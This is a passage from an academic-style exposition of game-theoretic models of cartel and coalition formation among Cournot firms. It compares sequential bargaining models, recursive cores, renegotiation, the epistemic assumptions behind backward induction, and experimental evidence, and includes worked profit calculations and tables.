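Five firms earn 1/36 each if they all stand alone. If two of them form a pair and the other three stand alone, each partner earns only 1/50, so the pair dissolves. Two pairs and a lone firm are stable, because each partner earns 1/32 and would cause a complete break-up by leaving, which would cut its profit to 1/36. A cartel of four facing a lone firm is not stable, because its members earn 1/36 each and would earn 1/32 as two pairs. A firm that leaves the full cartel therefore ends up facing two pairs and earns 1/16, more than its 1/20 share of the full cartel's profit.

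The two pairs hold together only because either of them could still dissolve. In Bloch's game, the first pair to form cannot dissolve, so the last two firms can split up without causing any further break-up. They then earn 1/25 each, while each member of the pair earns 1/50. Firms foresee this, so no pair forms. Being able to break an agreement later can therefore make it less risky to sign.

The same steps give these results for larger industries:

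| Firms | Equal share of the full cartel | Profit of a firm that leaves it alone | Coalition sizes if groups can only split | Coalition sizes in Ray and Vohra's bargaining model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/16 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/25 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/20 | 1/16 | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 6 | 1/24 | 1/16 | 3, 2, 1 or 2, 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| 7 | 1/28 | 1/16 | 3, 3, 1 | 6, 1 |
| 8 | 1/32 | 1/25 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 7, 1 |
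| 9 | 1/36 | 1/49 | 9 | 8, 1 |

The fourth column lists the stable structures with the fewest coalitions. In industries of five to eight firms, when a firm leaves, the outsiders form two or three smaller groups rather than uniting or all acting alone.

The full cartel is stable again with nine firms. A firm that left alone would set off a chain of departures ending in three pairs and three lone firms, and would earn 1/49. Four firms that left together would face a cartel of the other five and earn 1/36 each, the same as in the full cartel. Ray and Vohra suggest that full cooperation may appear and disappear as the number of players grows, because it is stable whenever the arrangements just short of it are unstable. In one of their public-good examples, everyone cooperates only when the number of players is a power of two. They computed the Cournot case up to nine firms and left the general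 pattern open.

They prove that either the full cartel is stable or some stable structure has fewer than 2√n − 1 coalitions. A lone firm gains by leaving the full cartel only if it then earns more than 1/(4n), its share of the cartel's profit. If it ends up as one of k sellers, this requires (k + 1)² to be below 4n. A larger group has even less to gain by leaving. An industry of a hundred firms therefore always has a stable structure with at most eighteen sellers.

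These results assume that a group thinking of leaving expects the most favourable stable structure it could bring about. This optimism matters with eight firms, where three pairs and two lone firms are also a stable outcome. A firm thinking of leaving the full cartel by itself would stay if it expected to become one of those lone firms, because it would earn 1/36 instead of 1/32.

### Coalitions that can also merge again

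In their survey, Ray and Vohra describe work from 2007 in which Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Licun Xue let separated groups merge again. Each group looks ahead to where the whole sequence of moves will end. Allowing groups to merge again makes the full cartel stable in a Cournot industry of any size.

The reason is that someone always wants to break up any partial cartel. Suppose n firms have formed k coalitions, with k at least 2. The largest coalition has at least n/k members, so at least one of them earns no more than

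k/(n(k + 1)²).

This is less than an equal share of the full cartel's profit, 1/(4n), because (k + 1)² exceeds 4k. That member therefore gains by leaving if its departure eventually leads back to the full cartel. Such departures continue until every firm is alone, and then all gain by uniting. Chander's defence of the gamma rule relies on a similar chain.

The argument depends only on the profits at the end of the chain, although the firm that leaves first earns more along the way. Ray and Vohra examine this with three players whose agreements last one period at a time. In one version, each player gets 12 under full cooperation, a lone free rider gets 16 and its former partners 7 each, and each gets 6 if all three act alone. A player who leaves gets 16 and then 6 before cooperation resumes, less than the 24 from staying for two periods, so patient players cooperate permanently. If the free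 rider gets 19, leaving brings 25, and the players keep moving between full cooperation, a pair with a free rider, and complete separation. They average about 9.67 each per period.

Three Cournot firms resemble the second version. In units of 1/144, a member of the full cartel earns 12, a firm facing a pair earns 16, and each of three separate firms earns 9. A firm that leaves the cartel earns 16 and then 9, or 25 in all, against 24 for staying. By this calculation, the cartel of three is not stable when agreements expire every period, though it is stable when they are permanent. The pair splits up in both cases.

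### Outsiders who settle among themselves

The recursive core applies the same stability test to the whole industry and to the firms that remain after a group leaves. Chen-Ying Huang and Tomas Sjöström proposed it in 2003, and Kóczy's *The Core in the Presence of Externalities* (2002) gives a similar definition. A departing group expects the outsiders to settle on an outcome in the core of the smaller game they then face. If this core is empty, any reaction is possible. If it contains several outcomes, the prediction depends on whether the group is optimistic or pessimistic.

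With three or four Cournot firms, the outsiders split up after one firm leaves, and the full cartel is in the core. With five firms, the four outsiders form two pairs, as they do when groups can only split. They can agree on this directly because Kóczy lets a group rearrange itself into several coalitions at once. His bargaining game that leads to the recursive core also lets one proposal name several coalitions, as in a merger that requires the new company to sell off a division.

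Both rules predict the same reaction from outsiders but different outcomes for the industry. Under the recursive core, any of the five firms can leave the full cartel and expect 1/16. Together they would need 5/16 to stay, but the cartel earns only 1/4. Two pairs and a lone firm are not stable either, because a member of a pair could leave and expect the other four, including the previously lone firm, to regroup as two pairs. The core is therefore empty. When groups can only split, the first firm to leave keeps its advantage because the others cannot regroup if another firm leaves.

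This fits Kóczy's result linking the pessimistic recursive core to equilibria that do not depend on who moves first, because five firms cannot all have the advantage of moving first.

Kóczy argues that his core is less sensitive to assumptions about behaviour than earlier ones. For example, if one firm leaves the full cartel in an industry of six, the core of the remaining game contains both a cartel of the other five and a split into a trio and a pair. An optimistic firm expects to earn 1/9 by leaving and a pessimistic one expects 1/16, but both would leave, since an equal share of the full cartel's profit is only 1/24. The gamma and delta rules, by contrast, lead to opposite conclusions about whether the full cartel is stable.

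### Chance and bids instead of a fixed order

In Montero's bargaining model, each proposer is chosen at random, and partners tend to settle for smaller shares than under Ray and Vohra's rule. The outsiders' reaction is still an equilibrium of the game they then play.

Montero does not apply the model to Cournot markets, but the bargaining rule can change the outcome there, for example in an industry of eleven firms. Under Ray and Vohra's rule, the first two firms stand alone and the other nine unite, because the first firm prefers earning 1/16 alone to half of the 1/9 that a pair would earn.

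If proposers are chosen at random, there is an equilibrium in which the first proposer does take a partner. The pair and the cartel of nine earn 2/9 in total, so a firm that does not yet know its role expects 2/99. A patient partner accepts about that much, leaving the proposer about 1/11, which is more than 1/16. The nine outsiders unite under either rule, but here they face one rival coalition instead of two lone firms, so the price is higher.

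Random proposers can also make outcomes harder to predict. In one of Montero's examples with five identical players, a coalition earns 4 with two members, 9 with three, 11.5 with four and 13 with five, whatever the others do. If everyone expects a trio to form and the remaining two players to pair up, each player expects 13/5, or 2.6, from the game. Recruiting a fourth member adds only 2.5, so a patient proposer stops at three. If everyone expects a coalition of four, which leaves the fifth player with nobody to join, each player expects 2.3 and the fourth member is worth recruiting. Both equilibria are symmetric and involve no delay.

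Zhang and Xue (2012) keep coalitions permanent but replace the fixed order of proposers with bidding. As Ray and Vohra describe it, all players bid at the same time on every possible move, and the move with the highest total bid goes ahead. Firms can therefore pay to influence the formation of a coalition they do not belong to, whereas in Ray and Vohra's model a proposer can pay only the partners it invites.

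Zhang and Xue show that their game always has an equilibrium that is fully efficient for the players. For Cournot firms, this would mean an immediate full cartel, since no other structure earns as much in total. With ten firms, the full cartel would earn 1/36 more than the combined profit of the lone firm and the cartel of nine that Bloch predicts. But Zhang and Xue also find that the game can have inefficient equilibria, so bidding does not guarantee a full cartel.

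### Mergers between two parties at a time

*Sequential Formation of Coalitions Through Bilateral Agreements in a Cournot Setting* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Porteiro, 2006) studies coalitions that grow through agreements between two parties. This rule makes it harder to reach a large cartel, because a merger of two Cournot sellers lowers their combined profit unless they are the only sellers. With three or more sellers, two will merge only if they expect others to follow.

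Suppose they expect the mergers to continue until one seller is left, and each seller at any stage expects an equal part of the final profit of 1/4. If two of k sellers merge, they become one of k − 1 and expect 1/(4(k − 1)). If nobody ever merged, they would earn 2/(k + 1)² between them, so they gain if

8(k − 1) < (k + 1)²,

which simplifies to (k − 3)² > 0. The first merger in an industry of ten would therefore pay, with an expected profit of 1/36 against 2/121. When three sellers are left, however, the merging pair only breaks even, at 1/8, while the third seller doubles its profit from 1/16 to 1/8 by waiting. Any delay before the final merger turns the pair's result into a loss.

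Whether sellers start merging can also depend on how the last two would divide their gain. If three sellers would not merge further, two of four sellers would lose by merging, since together they would earn 1/16 instead of 2/25. Four sellers would then not merge, and the same reasoning applies to five.

### Agreements that firms can reopen

Permanent agreements can keep players from reaching the largest total payoff. Suppose any two of three players can share 1, and all three together can share 1.2. Two patient players who cannot revise their agreement leave the third out, because they would have to give it more than the 0.2 it adds. If they can reopen the agreement, they first form a pair, which secures their shares, and then admit the third player on terms that leave nobody worse off. Daniel Seidmann and Eyal Winter analysed this gradual growth in 1998. As Ray and Vohra explain, the final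 result is efficient but the path usually is not, because the players lose income while the smaller coalition is in place.

When coalitions affect outsiders, reopening agreements restores efficiency only under certain conditions. Kyle Hyndman and Debraj Ray showed in 2007 that one sufficient condition is that the coalition of all players can always give everyone at least what they earn under any other structure. Their result covers equilibria in which players' plans depend only on the current state. It assumes that a player's coalition cannot change without that player's consent and that coalitions cannot pay each other.

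The Cournot market meets the main condition, because total profit is highest with a single seller. If firms can always renegotiate, a Cournot industry of any size therefore ends up as a full cartel. Armando Gomes reached a related result in 2005 for coalitions that can grow but not shrink.

The firms need not share equally in the end. Suppose that one of ten firms has left and the other nine have united, so that each side earns 1/9. The nine can now invite the lone firm back, but neither side will accept less than the 1/9 it already earns. If they split the remaining 1/36 equally, the lone firm gets 1/8, half of the monopoly profit, and each of the others gets 1/72. Each firm would have received 1/40 if all ten had united at the start. Leaving first is still profitable, but all ten firms now end up in one cartel, and buyers face the monopoly price.

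Without the condition on the coalition of all players, firms can stay in an arrangement even when another would make them all better off. In an example that Ray and Vohra call the failed partnership, players 1 and 2 earn 5 each as partners and player 3 gets nothing. All three would earn 6 by standing alone, but player 1 refuses to end the partnership because players 2 and 3 would then form their own, earning 10 each and leaving player 1 with nothing. Players 2 and 3 could solve the problem by promising not to form a partnership, if such a promise were enforceable. They could also pay player 1 enough in advance to let player 2 go.

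Advance payments can also do harm. Gomes and Philippe Jehiel studied three players who all do best when each stands alone. Any partnership lowers the profits of its two members and leaves the third player with nothing. If coalitions can pay each other, two players form a partnership anyway and wait for the third to pay them to dissolve it. No equilibrium of the kind Gomes and Jehiel consider lets the players settle permanently on standing alone. This can't happen to a full Cournot cartel with renegotiable agreements, because nobody can leave it without the consent of all its members.

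Renegotiation can also cause delay. Montero describes an example by Gomes in which each of three players wants the other two to form a coalition, so everyone waits. If coalitions are permanent, the first proposer commits to standing alone and bargaining ends at once. Montero also cites a model by Bloch and Gomes in which players can reopen agreements but can also take irreversible steps that rule out a larger coalition. These steps make the outcome inefficient again.

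## What firms must know and believe for the prediction to hold

Under the rules of Bloch and of Ray and Vohra, a firm that leaves a cartel of ten expects the other nine to unite, which would give it a profit of 1/9. Other negotiation rules can change that forecast. But even under the original rules, the forecast is right only if the firms themselves meet five conditions:

1. Every firm knows what each firm would earn in every coalition structure.
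2. At every stage, each firm chooses whatever earns it the most.
3. Each firm expects the others to do the same, even after a move that nobody expected.
4. All firms expect the same equilibrium, including the same choice by a firm that is indifferent between two options.
5. Firms ignore history, so their choices depend only on the coalitions already formed and the current offer.

### Knowing everyone's profits

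In their survey, Ray and Vohra assume complete information, which means that all firms know one another's profits. Identical Cournot firms can easily meet this condition because they only have to count sellers. But real firms have different costs, which are hard to observe.

Suppose that firm 1 leaves a cartel of three, and the other two can divide a joint profit however they like. Firm 3's unit cost is higher than that of the other two by x, measured as a fraction of a − c. As rivals, firms 2 and 3 would earn a total of

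((1 + x)² + (1 − 3x)²) / 16.

The other two firms would earn 1/9 if they merged, so merging is profitable for them once x is above 1/15, or about 6.7 percent. If firm 1 believes the gap is 5 percent, it expects to earn 0.069 by leaving the cartel, because the others would then split up, so it prefers an equal share of the full cartel's profit, 0.083. If the gap is really 8 percent, the others would stay together and firm 1 would earn 0.111 by leaving. A small mistake about one rival's costs can therefore keep a firm in a cartel that it would do better to leave.

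Firm 1 also has to know what firm 2 knows. If firm 2 moves next and mistakes firm 3 for a low-cost firm, it sees no gain in merging and stands alone.

The firms' profits don't have to be common knowledge, in the sense that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. According to Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, it is enough that this knowledge runs forwards, from each player to those who move later. They also cite work from the 1980s in which players behave very differently when they are unsure of one another's payoffs. In a Cournot industry, a firm might refuse every offer to pass for one that never joins cartels, hoping that the others will unite without it.

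### Caring only about profit

After one of ten firms has left the cartel, a second could punish the first by leaving too, which would stop the cartel of nine from forming. The second firm would give up about 0.004 in profit and reduce the first firm's profit by about 0.103. A firm willing to lose one dollar to reduce a free rider's profit by 25 dollars would therefore leave. If the first firm expected this, it would stay in the full cartel.

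Whether firms behave this way is an empirical question. Managers answer to shareholders, who presumably don't want to pay for revenge. But Balkenborg and Winter note that experiments contradict backward induction even in simple bargaining games, such as the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

### Expecting others to be rational

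Backward induction works only if each firm expects later firms to choose rationally. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality is enough to produce the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move in turn and see all earlier moves.

Balkenborg and Winter show that a weaker condition is enough. The last player must be rational, the player before must be rational and know this, the player before that must be rational and know both of these facts, and so on back to the start. Nobody needs to know whether earlier players were rational. They call this forward knowledge of rationality, and prove that it is the weakest condition on the players' rationality that guarantees backward induction across all games with the same order of moves.

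The theorem covers finite games in which no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. Bloch's size game, in which firms take turns choosing coalition sizes, is finite but has many ties. For example, a lone firm earns 1/16 in every structure with three sellers. These ties matter only when a firm has more than one best choice.

The Cournot forecasts require firms to know little of this. With three firms, a firm considering leaving the cartel only has to know that the next firm prefers 1/16 alone to 1/18 in a pair. With ten, suppose that firm 1 has left and firm 2 is considering it. The remaining eight would earn 1/16 as a cartel, which is too little to pay each of them the 1/121 that a firm can always earn alone. To predict that the eight will not stay together, firm 2 only has to believe that none of them will accept less than that.

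Firm 2 also has to rule out smaller groups, such as two cartels of four whose members would earn 1/100 each. Once one such cartel had formed, the last four firms would each earn at least 1/64 by standing alone, so they would not form a second. The first four would foresee this and not form a cartel either. A few similar steps rule out pairs and trios. Firm 1 has to know that firm 2 can work all this out, so the prediction requires a chain of perhaps half a dozen links rather than the infinitely many in common knowledge.

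Dufwenberg and Van Essen (2016), in *King of the Hill*, study games in which the prediction changes with the number of players, as it does for Cournot cartels. The prediction in these games requires weaker assumptions than backward induction usually does.

### After an unexpected move

Backward induction also describes what players would do at points that rational players never reach. Ken Binmore has argued since 1987 that this is a mistake. If a player makes an irrational move, the others have reason to doubt that player's rationality and may do better by abandoning their backward-induction strategies. Philip Reny similarly argued that in many games players cannot keep believing in one another's rationality at every point, because some points can be reached only by an irrational move.

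The usual illustration is the centipede game, in which two players take turns and each can end the game on their turn. A player who expects the other to stop next does better by stopping now, but both gain if play goes on for long enough. Under backward induction, the first player stops on the first turn. But if the first player carries on instead, the second player has seen backward induction fail and might reasonably carry on too. A first player who foresees this might then have a good reason to carry on.

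The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction, which seems to contradict Aumann's theorem that it does. Both define a rational player as one who would choose well at any point if play were to reach it. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces the disagreement to the phrase "if play were to reach it". Aumann keeps the players' expectations about later moves fixed when imagining that point being reached, while Stalnaker lets them change, because reaching the point is evidence about the players. Halpern builds one model in which each theorem holds under its own assumptions.

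It also matters whether players know that the others are rational or are only certain of it. In Aumann's model nobody can know something false, so a player who knows that the others are rational will never see them act irrationally. Aumann shows in *On the Centipede Game* (1998) that the first player stops at once even if the players' only common knowledge is that everyone will choose rationally at the points the game actually reaches. Ben-Porath assumes in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games* (1992) that players are only certain of one another's rationality at the start. They can be wrong, and play in the centipede game can then continue past the first move. Binmore has since accepted, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if knowledge is suitably reinterpreted.

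The dispute matters less for Cournot cartels than for the centipede game. When one of three firms leaves, the other two earn more by splitting up, whatever they think of the firm that left. In Bloch's size game no firm moves twice, so one firm's odd choice is weak evidence of how the others will behave.

In the full bargaining games, however, a firm can move again after making a mistake. Suppose the first of ten firms proposes the full cartel when it should have stood alone. The second firm can refuse and stand alone, but it earns its 1/9 only if the first firm then joins the other eight in a cartel. Someone who agrees with Binmore would say that the second firm can no longer be sure of this, because it has just seen the first firm misjudge its own interests. The second firm may still stand alone, since a modest chance that the cartel will form is enough to make that worthwhile, but the model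 assumes that the cartel is certain to form.

### What equilibrium adds

Common knowledge of rationality concerns what firms think of one another's reasoning, while equilibrium also requires them to be right about what the others will do. The two requirements lead to the same outcome in Aumann's theorem because backward induction leaves each player only one rational choice at each point.

The games of Bloch and of Ray and Vohra do not always have a last move from which to begin backward induction, because refusals can go on forever. Both models therefore assume that firms play an equilibrium. This is a stronger assumption than rationality alone, because a firm cannot work out by its own reasoning which of several equilibria its rivals have in mind. Ben-Porath needs conditions beyond certainty of rationality even to ensure that the outcome is one a Nash equilibrium could produce. One of these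 conditions is that each player gives some probability to what the others will actually do.

Because of the tie in the five-firm industry, the first firm can't predict whether the last four will unite just from knowing that they are rational. It also has to know how they will settle the tie. In Ray and Vohra's model the proposer's slight advantage settles it, but only if the firms know that delay is costly and that everyone takes the cost into account.

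### Strategies that ignore history

Ray and Vohra's bargaining game has a great many subgame perfect equilibria when there are three or more players. They concede that they have no logical grounds for excluding the equilibria that depend on history, and the restriction to stationary strategies affects the model's predictions more than their modest defence of it suggests.

Bloch compares his own history-dependent example to one by Avner Shaked, in which three players bargaining over a sum of money can end up with any division of it. The players all expect a particular division, however lopsided. If a proposer asks for more than its expected share, at least one of the other two is offered less than half of the money. That player refuses, because everyone now expects it to get the whole sum in the next round, and a patient player prefers to wait for that. No proposer therefore gains by departing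 from the expected division.

Three Cournot firms can use the same method. Neither Bloch nor Ray and Vohra work out this case, but it follows from the rules of Ray and Vohra's game. Suppose the firms expect a full cartel that gives 1/8 to firm 2 and 1/16 to each of the others. If firm 1 proposes to take more than 1/16, the other two have less than 3/16 between them, so one of them gets less than 3/32. That firm refuses, because the others now expect to give it 1/8. In this way, patient firms can sustain every division in the core under the gamma rule, which contains exactly the divisions that give each firm at least 1/16.

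With ten firms, history can change which coalitions form. Suppose one firm has left, and the second considers inviting the other eight into a cartel. All the firms expect any firm that refuses to get about 0.045 out of the cartel's profit of 0.111 in the next round, and each other member to get 1/121. One of the eight therefore refuses any offer the second firm can make, and the second firm ends up with 1/121 after a delay. It does better by standing alone at once. The rest then split up as well, and the firm that left first earns 1/121 instead of 1/9.

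The full cartel of ten can therefore hold in a subgame perfect equilibrium, as the gamma rule predicts, if the firms also reward anyone who refuses to leave as part of a group. Ray and Vohra's opposite prediction depends on stationarity. Bloch's game depends less on it, because its fixed shares leave no extra profit for rewarding a refusal.

One can still defend stationarity on practical grounds, because the history-dependent cartel works only if ten firms keep track of who refused whom and agree on whom to reward, all without a written agreement. But firms that have dealt with one another for years do remember who let them down. The assumption is probably least natural in old, concentrated industries, where cartels are also most likely.

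### How much doubt the predictions survive

In both models, a firm that leaves its coalition is certain how the others will regroup. A simple calculation, which is not from Bloch or from Ray and Vohra, shows how much doubt it would take to change the firm's decision.

Suppose the firm thinks that the outsiders will all unite with probability p and will otherwise all stand alone. It sees the final structure before it chooses its output, as in both models, so it earns either 1/9 or 1/(n+1)². It compares the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, with 1/(4n), an equal share of the full cartel's profit. Leaving pays if

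p > 9(n − 1)² / (4n(n − 2)(n + 4)).

| Firms | What the models predict if one leaves | Chance that the others unite above which leaving pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The others split up | 43% |
| 4 | The others split up | 32% |
| 5 | The others unite, or are indifferent | 27% |
| 7 | The others unite | 21% |
| 10 | The others unite | 16% |

With three firms, leaving the cartel pays if the chance that the other two stay together is above 3/7. An uninformed firm that gave each outcome an even chance would leave, and the full cartel would fail. The models' prediction that all three firms stay together therefore requires each firm to be fairly confident that the other two would split up if it left. The prediction that someone will leave a cartel of ten holds under a much wider range of beliefs, since leaving pays unless the chance that the other nine all split up exceeds about 84 percent.

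This second figure depends on what else the outsiders might do. If the nine form four coalitions whenever they don't split up completely, the firm that leaves earns 1/36 when they form four, slightly more than the 1/40 it earns by staying. It would then leave only if the chance of a complete split were below about 14 percent. If the nine are sure to form five or more coalitions, leaving never pays.

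The cartel of nine is more fragile than the first firm's decision to leave. Each member earns 1/81 and stays because the other eight would split up without it. If the eight stayed together, a firm that left would earn 1/16, so leaving is worthwhile if a member sees more than about a 7.5 percent chance of that. The eight would lose little by staying together, since each would earn 1/128 instead of 1/121.

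But all eight remaining firms would have to make this small sacrifice. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of agreeing to it, the chance that all would agree would be about 6 percent, still too low to tempt the ninth firm to leave. Independent mistakes are therefore unlikely to break up the cartel. A shared habit of sticking together is more dangerous, because each member could then leave, counting on the others to stay.

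### Looking ahead in the laboratory

Experiments can test some of these conditions separately. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), Johnson, Camerer and colleagues tested whether people look ahead, using a game in which two players alternate offers for at most three rounds. The sum to divide was $5.00 at first, $2.50 after one refusal and $1.25 after two, as in the team's earlier *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993). In the last round, the proposer can keep almost all of the $1.25. In the second round, the other player therefore has to offer $1.25 of the $2.50 and can keep the rest. In the first round, the proposer should offer $1.25 and keep $3.75.

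The average offer was $2.11, much closer to an equal split of $2.50 than to the equilibrium offer. Subjects may have cared about fairness or doubted that their opponent was rational. To check, the experimenters had some subjects bargain with computers that the subjects knew would play the equilibrium. In the working-paper version, Johnson and colleagues report an average offer of $1.84 to these computers, and $1.22 once the subjects had learned backward induction. About 70 percent of the drop from $2.11 to $1.22 therefore came only after subjects learned how to solve the game.

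The subjects also had to open boxes on a screen to see how much money was at stake in each round. Untrained subjects did not look at the amounts in the order or for the length of time that backward induction requires. When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11.

The results with trained subjects are the most relevant to cartels, because firms can hire advisers to solve the game. That a student in a laboratory computes only a few steps is therefore weak evidence against the models. But the trained subjects did not simply impose the equilibrium on untrained opponents. A firm that has solved the game still has to predict what rivals will do when they may not have solved it, and the Cournot forecast for ten firms takes more steps than solving three rounds of bargaining.

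High stakes don't guarantee foresight either. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants take turns spinning a wheel and backward induction gives the best strategy. Contestants systematically departed from it, though their choices improved over the years. Many seemed to consider only the next contestant rather than everyone still to play. A Cournot firm with the same habit would consider only what the next firm will do, and would not see why a cartel of nine forms but a cartel of eight does not.

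Centipede experiments also suggest that people often don't follow backward induction, which predicts that the first player will stop at the first move. In a 1992 experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, only about 5 percent of subjects did so. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that nearly 70 percent did among professional chess players matched with one another, but most other studies have not found such behaviour. These results are weaker evidence about cartels than they seem, because players in a centipede game gain a lot if both ignore backward induction, whereas the last eight firms in a Cournot industry of ten would lose by uniting.

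### Mergers and coalitions in the laboratory

Merger experiments come closer to the subject, though their rules differ from those of Bloch and of Ray and Vohra. Many of them concern what Stennek (2006), in *A New Perspective on Mergers and Acquisitions*, calls hold-up. Suppose one of three firms tries to buy both of its rivals at once. Each target reasons that if it refuses while the other sells, it will be one of only two firms left, so it demands a duopolist's profit. With Cournot profits, the buyer would have to pay 2/9 for the two targets out of a monopoly profit of 1/4. It would keep 1/36, less than the 1/16 it earned before, so the merger fails even though it would raise total profit.

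In the models of Bloch and of Ray and Vohra, the same three firms form a full cartel because a single refusal cancels the whole proposal, so the firm that refuses can't count on the other two colluding without it. The hold-up problem arises when a target that has accepted remains bound even after the other target refuses. Stennek argues that hold-up only delays such mergers, since some firm eventually loses patience and makes the deal.

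In a laboratory merger game, some profitable mergers failed because staying outside them was even more profitable, which supported the hold-up argument. Some mergers that should have occurred in equilibrium also failed, because they required an unequal split of the gains. This second result is a bigger problem for the Cournot forecast, which requires nine firms to accept 1/81 each while a tenth earns 1/9. The experiment does not test that forecast directly, though, because its unequal shares were among the merging firms, and the nine Cournot firms share equally among themselves.

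Darai, Roux and Schneider (2020) let subjects choose whether, when and to whom to send merger bids, and observed more bids when prices were close to cost. This suggests that firms turn to mergers when informal cooperation fails. The models leave out informal cooperation because they assume that coalitions always compete unless they have signed an agreement with each other.

Bolton and Brosig-Koch (2012), in *How do coalitions get built*, studied a three-person game in which one player, the builder, can form a coalition and later extend it. The coalition affects the player left outside. Many groups ended with a two-person coalition, although a coalition of all three could have earned more in total. The proposed explanation is that the builder didn't know how little the others would accept. The three-person coalition became more common when the players could talk beforehand, even though their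 promises weren't binding. Ray and Vohra's proposers don't have this problem, because in equilibrium they know exactly which offer each partner will accept.

Another experiment used a public-good game in which agreements form one after another and larger coalitions contribute more. Total payoffs are highest when everyone joins a single agreement, but the theory says this agreement should fail because someone gains by staying out, and it predicts two coalitions of unequal size instead. The subjects' outcomes were at first even less efficient than predicted. With experience, they moved away from the predicted structure and reached the full agreement more often, and they seemed to sign agreements in order to cooperate rather than to free ride.

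Experiments on cartels have mostly been unable to test for partial cartels, because they used two sellers, or three sellers with a rule that all must agree. Even without that rule, three or four sellers would be too few, since both models then predict a full cartel, which subjects might also choose out of fairness or habit. With six sellers, the models predict that one will stand alone and the other five will form a cartel. If the lone seller repeatedly earned 1/9 and the others 1/45 each, it would be hard to explain the result without the reasoning in the models.

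## Firms with rough beliefs about outsiders

In the models of Bloch and of Ray and Vohra, a firm that leaves a cartel knows how the remaining firms will regroup. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2012), in *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms*, assume that no group of firms can predict this. A group considering leaving the full cartel instead assigns a probability to every way the outsiders might divide themselves. It then chooses the output that maximises its expected profit, and leaves if this profit exceeds its share of the cartel's.

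They justify the assumption by the size of the problem. They cite a 1999 result by Tuomas Sandholm and colleagues that finding the most profitable grouping of all players is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

### The logit rule

In their main example, the group expects outsiders to be more likely to choose groupings that earn them more, but not certain to choose the best one. The idea comes from Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's 1995 logit model, in which players sometimes make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones.

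Let l be the number of coalitions that the outsiders form. In a Cournot market they then face l + 1 sellers in all, counting the group that left, and earn a total of Π(l) = l/(l + 2)². Let K(l) be the number of ways to divide the outsiders into l coalitions. The probability of l coalitions is

K(l)e^Π(l) / (K(1)e^Π(1) + K(2)e^Π(2) + … ),

where the sum in the denominator runs up to the number of outsiders. With five firms, one of which leaves, the rule gives these probabilities:

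| Coalitions among the four outsiders | Ways to form them | Outsiders' total profit | Probability under the logit rule | Probability if all 15 ways are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.125 | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.120 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.111 | 6.6% | 6.7% |

The last two columns are almost the same. The outsiders' profits are small and differ little from one another, so the exponential gives them nearly equal weights, and the probabilities depend almost entirely on the counts K(l). Assigning equal probability to every grouping, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011) did a year earlier in *Cooperative oligopoly games*, is therefore a good approximation to the logit rule and much easier to calculate with.

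### Choosing output without knowing the structure

The group that leaves has to set its output before it learns how many rivals it faces, but the outsiders know their own structure when they set their output.

Measure quantities in units of (a − c)/b, so that the margin between price and cost is 1 minus total sales. Suppose the group sells q and each of l outside coalitions sells x. A coalition that knows its market expands until the margin equals its own quantity, so

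x = 1 − q − lx, and hence x = (1 − q)/(l + 1).

The margin is equal to x, so it is also (1 − q)/(l + 1). The group doesn't know l, but it can take the average over its beliefs. Write t for the expected value of 1/(l + 1). The expected margin is then t(1 − q), and the group expands until this equals its own quantity:

q = t(1 − q), and hence q = t/(1 + t).

Its expected profit is its quantity times the expected margin, which is

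(t/(1 + t))².

If the group is certain that l coalitions will form, t is 1/(l + 1) and the formula gives 1/(l + 2)², the usual Cournot profit with l + 1 sellers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call t a "probabilistic harmonic number". In this market, the group's beliefs matter only through t.

### Equal odds for every grouping

With three firms, the two outsiders either unite or split up, each with probability one half. So t is the average of 1/2 and 1/3, which is 5/12, and a firm that leaves the cartel expects a profit of (5/17)², or 0.0865. Its share of the full cartel's profit is 1/12, or 0.0833, so it leaves. The table repeats the calculation for larger industries and adds what the firm would earn if the outsiders reacted as the sequential models predict.

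| Firms | Ways the outsiders can group | t | Lone firm expects | Equal share of the full cartel | Lone firm's profit in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.417 | 0.0865 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.350 | 0.0672 | 0.0625 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.302 | 0.0539 | 0.0500 | 0.1111 |
| 10 | 21,147 | 0.189 | 0.0252 | 0.0250 | 0.1111 |
| 11 | 115,975 | 0.177 | 0.0226 | 0.0227 | 0.0625 |
| 20 | 5.8 trillion | 0.115 | 0.0107 | 0.0125 | 0.0400 |

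With equal odds, a firm leaves the full cartel in industries of three to ten firms and stays when there are more. Larger groups have less incentive to leave than a single firm. With eleven firms, for example, a pair that left would expect to earn 0.0126 per member.

The equilibrium models predict nearly the reverse, with a full cartel forming among up to four firms but not among five or more. With three or four firms, equal odds make a firm too optimistic, because it sees a fair chance of facing a rival cartel that would actually dissolve. With eleven or more, they make it too pessimistic, because it expects the outsiders to split up when most of them would unite.

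Both approaches predict that a firm will leave the full coalition in industries of five to ten firms, but for different reasons. In an industry of ten, a firm with equal-odds beliefs expects to gain about 1 percent by leaving, while the equilibrium models predict that it will earn more than four times its share of the full coalition's profit. Equal odds also amount to a fairly specific forecast, since 96 percent of the 21,147 ways to group nine outsiders have between three and six coalitions. Only one has all nine together, which is the outcome that both sequential models predict.

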